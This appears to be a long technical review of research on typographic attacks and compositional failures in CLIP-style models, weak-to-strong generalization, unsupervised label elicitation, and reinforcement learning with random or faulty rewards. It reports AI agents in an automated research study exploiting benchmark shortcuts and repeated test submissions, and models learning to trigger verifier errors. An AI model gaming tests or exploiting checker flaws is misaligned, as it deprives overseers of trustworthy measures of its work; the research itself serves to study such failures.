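The benchmark *SCAM* (2025) pairs photographs of objects next to misleading handwritten words with photographs of the same scenes without the words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of these attacks on household robots, reports that SCAM covered 99 image-text models and that their accuracy fell by 26% on average with the words present. In *From What to How*, larger CLIP models were better at telling true examples of a class from misleading ones, but the misleading examples included visual shortcuts and ambiguous words as well as writing.

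*Dyslexify* (2025) describes how to find and suppress the components of CLIP that make it sensitive to writing in images, without retraining the model. This suggests that CLIP reads text and recognises objects partly through different components. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) tests another defence on five CLIP models, some very large, using pictures to which an image editor has added realistic misleading text.

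### Who is chasing whom

A model can recognise a dog and a cow and still confuse "a dog chasing a cow" with "a cow chasing a dog". Each example in the Winoground test has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. CLIP-style models score only slightly above chance on it, according to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025).

*Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that on another set of paired pictures and captions, a small CLIP model made every match correctly in 11.2% of cases, below the 16.7% expected from random guessing. A model that ignores word order would be expected to do this badly, because it represents the two captions almost identically, so it tends to choose the same picture for both and gets one wrong.

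CLIP's training does little to reward learning word order. A random batch seldom contains conflict cases, in which two captions have the same words in a different order, so a model can find nearly every match by treating a caption as an unordered list of words.

The model does sometimes capture the details, though. In the same paper, dividing each picture into a grid and each caption into segments at test time, without retraining, raised the score from 11.2% to as much as 25.5%. On controlled pairs about colour, it rose from 1.2% to 57.4%, so CLIP had often detected the right colours but failed to match them to the right objects. For pairs about size, the best score was only 6.5%.

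Retraining also helps. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports improvements over CLIP of 21.9% on a word-order test and 14.4% on relations between objects, but only 5.8% on attributes.

The difficulty persists in some newer models. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how well models judge the parts of a scene separately and together. OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2 and Qwen3 scored about 12 to 17 points lower when they had to judge the parts together. CE-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained to reject captions with small deliberate changes, did better on the joint test than on the separate ones. Its training included many of the conflict cases that web captions lack.

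## Strong models trained on weak labels or on none

Supervision is harder when the supervisor understands the task less well than the model does. People who caption photographs can see what is in them, even if they write down very little of it, but people may one day have to judge a million lines of complicated code that they can't fully follow. Researchers simulate this problem by training a large pretrained model on labels from a smaller model. The large model often becomes more accurate than its labels, an effect OpenAI researchers named weak-to-strong generalization.

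### How much of the gap a student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment:

1. Train a small model (the teacher) on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large pretrained model (the student) on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

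The result is a fraction called the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. In one experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6% on ImageNet. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a newer network that had learned from images without any labels. Trained on AlexNet's labels, the student reached 64.2%, against 74.9% with correct labels, so the PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. A student using a smaller DINO network reached only 60.7%, against 63.7% with correct labels, but its PGR was higher, at 0.58. PGR measures how much of the possible improvement over the teacher a student achieves, so a student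 with a higher PGR may still be less accurate.

Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 text-classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

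Burns and colleagues also tried letting the student disagree with its teacher. They added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

(1 − γ) × loss(prediction, teacher's label) + γ × loss(prediction, student's own answer)

In the version that *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) describes, γ starts at 0 and rises steadily to a preset maximum. This is equivalent to training on a blend of the two labels. Suppose the student gives "cow" a probability of 80% and the teacher's label is "no cow". With γ = 0, training pushes the 80% towards 0%. With γ = 0.6, it pushes only towards 60%, so the student keeps its answer. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the extra term raised the median PGR on text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made results slightly worse for smaller students.

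AI agents have since found much better methods. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences, using two small open models, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then devised and ran their own experiments for a total of 800 hours and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, while their second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse.

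The scores on maths and coding are better evidence for the methods than the 0.97 on the chat test, because the agents could submit predictions on the chat test as often as they liked and keep whatever scored well. The agents also found shortcuts in the benchmarks. In the maths data, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so a model could score well without using the teacher's labels or its own knowledge. Anthropic disqualified entries that used such shortcuts.

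One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines its label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student thinks answer A is better with 80% probability, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

and the corrected label is still A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the figure falls to 31% and the label becomes B. Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, and accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's own preferences between answers were too weak on that data to correct many labels. They suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way, since they only had the model choose between "A" and "B" in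 a single step.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student's extra accuracy can't come from the labels, and the main candidate for its source is the concepts the student already has from pretraining. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on the labels of a teacher with 70% accuracy. Its explanation is that the two models know different things, so each is right on some examples that the other gets wrong.

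Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can outperform its weak teacher in a two-layer network. The student learns the easy, task-specific part of a concept from the teacher and keeps the hard part, which the teacher never learned, from pretraining. They also show that a student can improve on its teacher without having better concepts. A teacher that penalises large weights too little fits the noise in its labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can smooth out some of that noise. In their basic linear model, this gain disappears if the teacher's penalty was already strong enough.

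Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse where a student must start. Let r be the distance between the student's weights and the correct ones. Near the correct weights, training pulls the student towards them with a strength of at least

μr − φ

where μ depends on the task and φ limits how far the teacher's bias can distort the training signal. While r is greater than φ/μ, the student is sure to be pulled in the right direction. Closer in, the teacher's bias can cancel the pull, so accuracy improves at first and then levels off. Halving the bias halves the distance at which this can happen.

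The formula holds only in a region around the correct weights, and a randomly initialised model almost certainly starts outside it. The theory covers concepts that are hard to learn from scratch, and such a model fails to learn them even with correct labels. Pretraining puts the student inside the region. The proof guarantees a region of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the correct direction for three common kinds of network unit, but in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

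Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of snapshots from the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early snapshots did worse than their teachers. The ability to beat a teacher appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining, and it correlated with how far the model represented concepts as simple directions in its activations. The correlation fits the theory, but many other abilities also improve over the same period.

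### Which mistakes the student copies

Knowing the concept doesn't help a student that learns to imitate its teacher instead. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments did copy some mistakes, since in many cases they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. But larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

A small experiment with linear classifiers helps explain this. Burns and colleagues gave the student all of a language model's internal features for a set of science questions and the teacher only some of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly. Trained on the teacher's labels, the student was barely more accurate than the teacher. The researchers then randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was only as accurate as the teacher's labels. A student trained on these was substantially more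 accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a teacher's labels, the student roughly recovered that teacher's accuracy, because it removed the random errors and kept the patterned ones.

A small teacher model's mistakes follow from its weights, but they can look random to a larger student model that represents the task differently and sees limited data. With more training, the student starts to learn those mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the text tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. With unlimited data, a student that fits the teacher's labels should copy the teacher and recover none of the performance gap.

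Human mistakes may be easier for a strong model to copy than a small model's mistakes. A model pretrained on human writing has been trained extensively to predict what people will say, so it could learn to give the answer a person would give. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. They also note that many of their tasks probably appear in some form in the student's pretraining text. The DINO experiment avoids this second problem because DINO had never seen a class label.

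How easily the student can find the concept also matters. Burns and colleagues first trained students to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, without any information about which answers people preferred. This raised PGR on the preference task by about 10 to 20 points. In another experiment, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on an untrained student's final activations reached 72% accuracy, while training the whole student on correct labels reached 82%. When the student had first been trained on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Weak supervision had therefore made the concept easier to read from the activations, by more than was apparent from the student's own answers.

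### Using weak labels as a hint

These results suggest treating weak labels as a hint about which concept is wanted and letting the student supply the answers. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that should answer questions like a pirate. The teacher, a small model called Falcon 7B, gets the style right but many facts wrong. For example, it says that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when it was Paul Newman.

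Training GPT-3.5 directly on such answers teaches it the style along with the teacher's weaknesses. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the retrained model promised some in pirate language but gave none, although the original model had no trouble with the question. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, this kind of training can't remove a teacher's bias. Holding the student close to its original behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because that behaviour isn't the intended one either.

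Their alternative is to put several of the teacher's answers in GPT-3.5's prompt before a new question. GPT-3.5 infers the style from the examples but uses its own knowledge, so it names Paul Newman in pirate speech. These new answers become the training data. In the theory, this works if the student already has the intended concept among its possible ways of answering, and if the teacher's answers point to that concept more than to any other. Pirate speech meets both conditions. But if the teacher's answers all shared a political slant, they might point to the slant instead.

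### Teachers that rely on a shortcut

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study whether a student can also avoid a shortcut that its teacher relies on. They consider data like Waterbirds, where a minority of examples have an unusual background. The minority's share can differ between three sets of data: η_ℓ in the labelled data that trains the teacher, η_u in the data that the teacher labels for the student, and η_t in the test data.

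In the linear model, the label is a number that depends only on core features. Group features indicate whether the background is typical. The teacher and student can both represent the correct rule, but the teacher has only a small number of noisy labels. Its representation also mixes core and group features heavily, so its mistakes vary with the background. The student's representation mixes them less.

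The formulas are simplest when the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data. The expected errors are then proportional to

- teacher: p + m(η_t − η_ℓ)²
- student: 1 + m(η_u − η_ℓ)²

where p is one more than the number of background features the teacher uses, and m measures how different typical and unusual backgrounds look to it. With p = 2, m = 20 and a balanced test set (invented figures apart from the test set's balance), the errors are:

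| Minority share in teacher's data | Minority share in student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.00 | 5.05 |

Balancing the student's data makes the student much worse if the teacher learned from unbalanced data. The student learns the teacher's average error on the examples it receives, and this average is smallest when those examples resemble the ones the teacher trained on. The student doesn't learn how the teacher's mistakes vary with the background, because its features can't express that variation. The student's advantage over its teacher shrinks as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. In the last row the student does worse than its teacher, and more data from the same source wouldn't help.

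The first row is a best case, because the student inherits part of the teacher's dependence on backgrounds if the two models represent them in similar ways. In the theory, the teacher's mistakes would also disappear with enough labels, so it doesn't cover a teacher that would keep calling waterbirds on land "landbirds" however much data it had.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues come closer to that case. They paired five pretrained image networks as teachers and students and trained only the final layers. They used Waterbirds, face photographs in which age is correlated with gender, cats and dogs placed indoors or outdoors, and ImageNet-9, where objects usually have typical backgrounds. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the teacher had trained on the original, unbalanced data, students whose data had the same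 imbalance on average beat their teachers on all four datasets, but this advantage shrank as the students' data became more balanced.

Conflict cases are the best evidence against a shortcut when their labels are correct. But when the labels come from a teacher that relies on the shortcut, many of these examples reinforce it. Collecting more images of waterbirds on land and having a biased model label them could therefore remove part of the student's advantage.

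Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know which examples are in the minority. After training the student on the teacher's labels, they pick out the examples on which it is most confident and train it again on those. The second round uses the loss

(1 − sᵠ) / q

where s is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The usual loss, −log s, has no upper limit, while this one can't exceed 1/q. With q = 0.7, a label that the student considers 1% likely costs about 1.4 instead of 4.6, so a few labels that the student finds implausible have less influence.

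When only the teacher's data were unbalanced, choosing confident examples also removed a larger share of the minority, which brought the student's data closer to the teacher's. The remedy improved average accuracy over plain weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, imbalance and model pair. Worst-group accuracy rose by a relative 21% on Waterbirds and 4% on the face photographs. Gains were smaller when the second round used all the examples or the usual loss.

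### Labels that a model chooses for itself

If the student can rely mainly on concepts it already has, the teacher may be unnecessary. One of the Claude agents' methods came close to doing without the teacher and reached a PGR of 0.93. It first searched inside the student, without using labels, for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones. It then used the teacher's labels to decide which end of the direction meant "better", and trained the student mainly on examples where the direction and the teacher's labels agreed.

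*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* dispenses with the teacher altogether. Its method, internal coherence maximization, gives a score to a whole set of labels:

score = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the others. By itself it would favour giving every example the same label, so the second part counts violations of simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be true. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

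Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the best score.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls, accept the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

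The search can relabel examples, which lets it undo early mistakes. The model then trains on the final labeled examples or uses them in its prompt.

The method did as well as training on correct labels for maths problems and common misconceptions. It did better than training on individual annotators' labels at judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, as measured by agreement with the majority of four people. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, people were right about 60% of the time. The method and training on the correct answers both reached 80%, so the model could do the task better than human labels could have taught it to.

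The researchers also used a scaled-up version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the pretrained model label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on these labels, and used its scores to train the assistant. They trained a second assistant using human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses in its products. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants similar scores on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

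The method failed on a task that the researchers designed to be impossible for it. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and created pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The instructions asked only which poem was better. The labels that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced matched the person's preference no better than chance. Without any labels from the person, the model could use only what it had already learned about good poems, which has little to do with whether they mention the sun. The person could have conveyed the rule with a handful of labels.

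### When another concept is more salient

A model may also know the intended concept and still settle on a different one, because the score above doesn't measure truth. For example, a model might predict each label for 100 political statements with 90% confidence if the labels follow factual accuracy and with 95% if they follow political leaning (invented figures). The logarithms of these probabilities sum to about −10.5 and −5.1, respectively. If neither set of labels contains contradictions, the search should favor the labels that follow political leaning.

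Canavan and colleagues tested how much such competition matters for a range of methods, some without labels and some with labels only for an easier task. Several of these methods look for a direction in the model's activations. One, contrast-consistent search, makes two versions of each question, one with "Yes" added and one with "No", and looks for a direction along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Another takes the direction along which the differences between the two versions vary most, so it selects whichever feature produces the most variation, which is almost literally the most salient one.

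They began with pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a misleading cue to one of the two at random. Because the cue was unrelated to correctness, a method that had found the truth should not have been affected by it. When the cue was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, is presumably more sensitive to a stated opinion than to exclamation marks.

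The political statements had separate, uncorrelated labels for accuracy and leaning. Every method labelled mainly by leaning when the prompt asked about leaning, but nearly all also did so when it asked about accuracy, so they had only seemed to follow instructions. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. The exception was a method that feeds the model's answers back into its prompt as examples over several rounds.

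Canavan and colleagues conclude that salience mostly determines which feature these methods find. However, they didn't measure salience separately, and they infer it partly from which features the methods find. Their strongest evidence is the test with two questions about the same statements, because the answers mostly stayed the same when the wording of the question changed.

The mix of correct and incorrect examples can matter too, and in real data nearly all of them might be correct. When every maths solution in the training set was correct, the methods that search for a direction did considerably worse than with a balanced set. When every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with the balanced set, which the researchers hadn't expected. Without some labels, nobody can tell which kind of imbalance a dataset has.

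The methods' scores also didn't show when a question had no correct answer. In a mixture of maths solutions and statements of political values, a good method would score the value statements near the middle of the range. All the methods without labels for the task itself scored them about as confidently as the maths solutions.

One response is to find many directions and combine them, in the hope that at least some track the truth. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 directions, either by a vote or by giving more weight to those that did well at comparing the sizes of numbers, an easy task with known answers. On the political statements, some ensembles were the only methods whose labels matched the statements' accuracy better than their political leaning, but ensembles didn't reliably help elsewhere. A vote among many directions still follows whatever feature most of them track. The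 easy task can only rule out a competing feature that gives wrong answers on it, and comparing numbers is unlikely to expose a preference for one side's politics.

Canavan and colleagues tested a method that needs less compute than internal coherence maximization and that earlier work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy. They didn't test internal coherence maximization itself, fine-tuning, or the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. They warn that failures could go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful where nobody has correct answers to check against. Anyone who checked only whether the labels were consistent and the model was confident would have judged the results on the political statements a success. A small set of trusted labels could have exposed the problem if it included false statements from both sides.

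## Sparse and noisy rewards for language models

Language models learn much of their skill at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and receive a score for each attempt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers can be checked by a program called a verifier. The verifier gives 1 point if the final answer matches a reference and 0 if it doesn't. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a correct answer gets the point whether the model derived it soundly, guessed it or memorised it.

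### One bit for a page of reasoning

Many reasoning models learn through a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at the same problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, write the score of attempt i, called its advantage, as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

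where rᵢ is the attempt's reward. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the two right attempts more likely and every token in the other six less likely. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

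GRPO also limits how far a token's probability can move, which is known as clipping. Once the probability is, say, 20% above or below its value when the model wrote the attempt, the algorithm ignores updates that would move it further from that value.

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

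which is 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, and the reward doesn't identify which of them mattered. More attempts at the same problems don't help much either. If a training set has eight problems whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, the answer key holds at most about 80 bits, however often the model tries them. A model that gets better at mathematics in general after such training must owe most of the improvement to something other than the reward.

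### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how little information a reward could carry and still help. They used five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open Alibaba model that had already seen a great deal of mathematical text, and then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

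| An attempt earns 1 point if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones, but they rarely worked on models from other families. OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 6.1 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards and lost 5.7 with random ones.

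Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with any of the weak or random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, and much of the improvement in accuracy came from problems on which the model switched from words to code. Simply making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

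With correct rewards, by contrast, the model used code more at first and then less as it got better at solving problems in words. So although the final scores were similar, the correct rewards probably taught the model something that the random ones didn't.

### Why random rewards might help

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if rewards are random and most of the model's attempts are right, most of the rewarded attempts and most of the penalised ones will be right, and their effects on the model should cancel on average. The high share of right attempts therefore doesn't by itself explain why random rewards help.

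Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a token whose probability is 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks increases, but it blocks further decreases once the probability falls below 0.68. Random rewards therefore make the token more likely on balance. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and its probability can reach both, so the two effects roughly cancel. Over many updates, clipping would strengthen whatever the model already does with high confidence, such as writing Python.

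When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady gains disappeared, and individual runs got better or worse by chance. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, often saw improvement without clipping and sometimes a decline with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that the ordinary update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. The correction could still matter, because small pushes in a constant direction can add up while larger random ones cancel. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence than this ratio that something else can produce the gains.

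Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could do this for any problem. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, correct rewards led to steady improvement and random rewards had no reliable effect.

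In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside Qwen. After training on misleading rewards, the model became better at predicting the answers to leaked problems but worse at predicting the text of the problems. They traced the recall to a few middle layers, and could raise or lower accuracy on leaked problems by adjusting neurons there. They did not find this mechanism in Llama or OLMo2.

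Part of the gain may also come from a low starting point. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much worse when its input follows the usual chat format, and training with random rewards mostly restored the score it gets without that format. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the *Spurious Rewards* team, an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat what better prompting achieves on its own, and by that standard the random rewards taught the model very little.

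Leaked tests can't explain every case, though. *Mirage or Method?* found no sign of leakage in a set of puzzles about newly defined mathematical operations, yet random rewards also helped there. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Both models could already solve many of these puzzles if they had several tries. On another kind of puzzle, which Qwen2.5-7B could hardly solve, random rewards raised its score only from 0.8% to 1.2%, while correct rewards raised it to 16.8%.

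Chen and colleagues likewise argue that strong models benefit most. A version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 with random rewards, before its training became unstable. (It may have seen the test too.) In their theory, random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. If c of G attempts are correct, random rewards lose an average of

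c(G − c)/G

of the push towards correct answers that a perfect verifier would give. For 16 attempts, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But a perfect verifier's push is also c(G − c)/G, so on average random rewards lose all of it. The theory can explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they should improve.

### Same answers, same rewards, different results

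The newest experiments separate the model that learns from the model that writes the answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two snapshots of the same OLMo2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more selective data. Each snapshot wrote answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the researchers gave those answers random rewards. They then trained both snapshots on the same answers and rewards, 16 times for each combination of learner and writer.

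| Answers written by | Average gain of earlier snapshot (points) | Average gain of later snapshot (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later snapshot | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later snapshot gained more than the earlier one from either set of answers. The accuracy of the answers can't explain this, because both snapshots received the same ones. Leaked tests probably don't explain it either, since the problems were synthetic.

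The results varied widely between runs. In one run, the later snapshot rose from 13.5% to 80.0% when trained on the earlier snapshot's answers, although its average gain was only 4.5 points. Choosing the best of 16 runs requires an answer key, so the averages are a better measure of what random rewards can do. But the averages also varied across twelve snapshots from the later stage, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

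In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics, but it prompts the model to write something like a solution, and random rewards can then reinforce useful habits by chance.

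Gupta and Joshi still regard the cause as an open question. But the explanations are compatible, and the cause may differ between models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised some answers and also had a useful tendency to write code, and either could produce a large gain on MATH-500.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Verifiers used in practice are much better than coin flips, but they make errors. A simple program may reject "0.5" because the reference is "1/2". Language models used as verifiers more often accept wrong answers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

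If errors depend only on whether the answer is right, their effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for random rewards. The language model above has a J of about 0.5, so learning should be slower but still go in the right direction. When both error rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η. Random label errors shrink a classifier's preference for the core feature over a shortcut by the same factor.

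Qwen2.5-7B fits this prediction well. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was 0.4. The formula omits the model's prior knowledge, which evidently matters a lot.

Patterned errors are more dangerous if the model can learn to trigger them. In one arithmetic experiment, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. A model can exploit such an error only if it produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a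 Qwen model.

### Learning from eight problems

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models under three kinds of weak supervision: very few problems, wrong reference answers, and rewards that a model generates for itself. For each model, it used only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so every problem was within the model's reach.

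They measured when learning stopped by the saturation step, the first training step at which the average reward reaches 99% of its maximum. After training on just eight maths problems, the results were:

| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on hard science questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

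Gains are measured at the saturation step. Llama mastered the eight problems several times faster than the Qwen models but learned much less that carried over to other problems. At saturation, Qwen models trained on eight problems did about as well as those trained on 2,048.

The MATH-500 figures probably overstate what Qwen learned. A larger Qwen maths model gained 21.0 points on MATH-500 after training on eight problems about graphs. Random rewards gave the same model almost exactly the same gain in experiments by Shao and colleagues, so some of the improvement may come from answer format or memory. The gains on science questions are smaller but harder to attribute to either.

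To test the effect of wrong reference answers, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, using up to 2,048 problems. With 30% of the references wrong, most models did about as well as when all the references were correct. On maths and science, Qwen models kept improving with as many as 70% wrong, while Llama's results worsened once 50% were wrong. Qwen's results also worsened at that point on graph problems, which are probably rare in its pretraining data. Llama's reward during training on maths was nearly the same however many references were wrong, which suggests that it was just learning the reference answers.

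Rewards without any reference answers were the least reliable. One method rewards an attempt for agreeing with the majority of the model's attempts. This can work even when the majority is often wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where only 37% of majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong attempts rarely agreed with a wrong majority. In the experiments of Rahman and colleagues, however, majority voting brought lasting gains only for the Qwen maths models. A general Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, converging on the same output every time. Rewarding the model's own confidence led to collapse in every setting.

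### Reasoning that supports the answer

Llama's attempts were more varied than Qwen's, so trying too few approaches does not explain why it saturated early. The models differed in what Rahman and colleagues call faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning agrees with the answer and contains what is needed to justify it, as judged by another language model. On maths, far fewer of Llama's correct answers followed from its reasoning, as would be expected if it had memorised them.

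Faithfulness alone didn't separate the models on every subject, since nearly all of them scored highly on science. So Rahman and colleagues also measured variety among only the faithful attempts. On all three subjects, the model that generalised best had the most variety by this measure. They arrived at this combined measure after the simpler ones had failed, so it needs testing on other models.

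The same reward can train one model to use a sound method and another to recall the answer. Chen and colleagues idealise a training step as multiplying each option's probability by exp(η × advantage), where η is the step size, and then rescaling. Suppose one model uses a sound method on 30% of its attempts at a problem, recalls the answer on 3%, and gets the rest wrong, while a second model has the first two percentages reversed (invented figures). The method and the recalled answer earn the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Once the wrong attempts have disappeared, both models earn perfect reward, but the first uses the method 91% of the time and the second only 9%.

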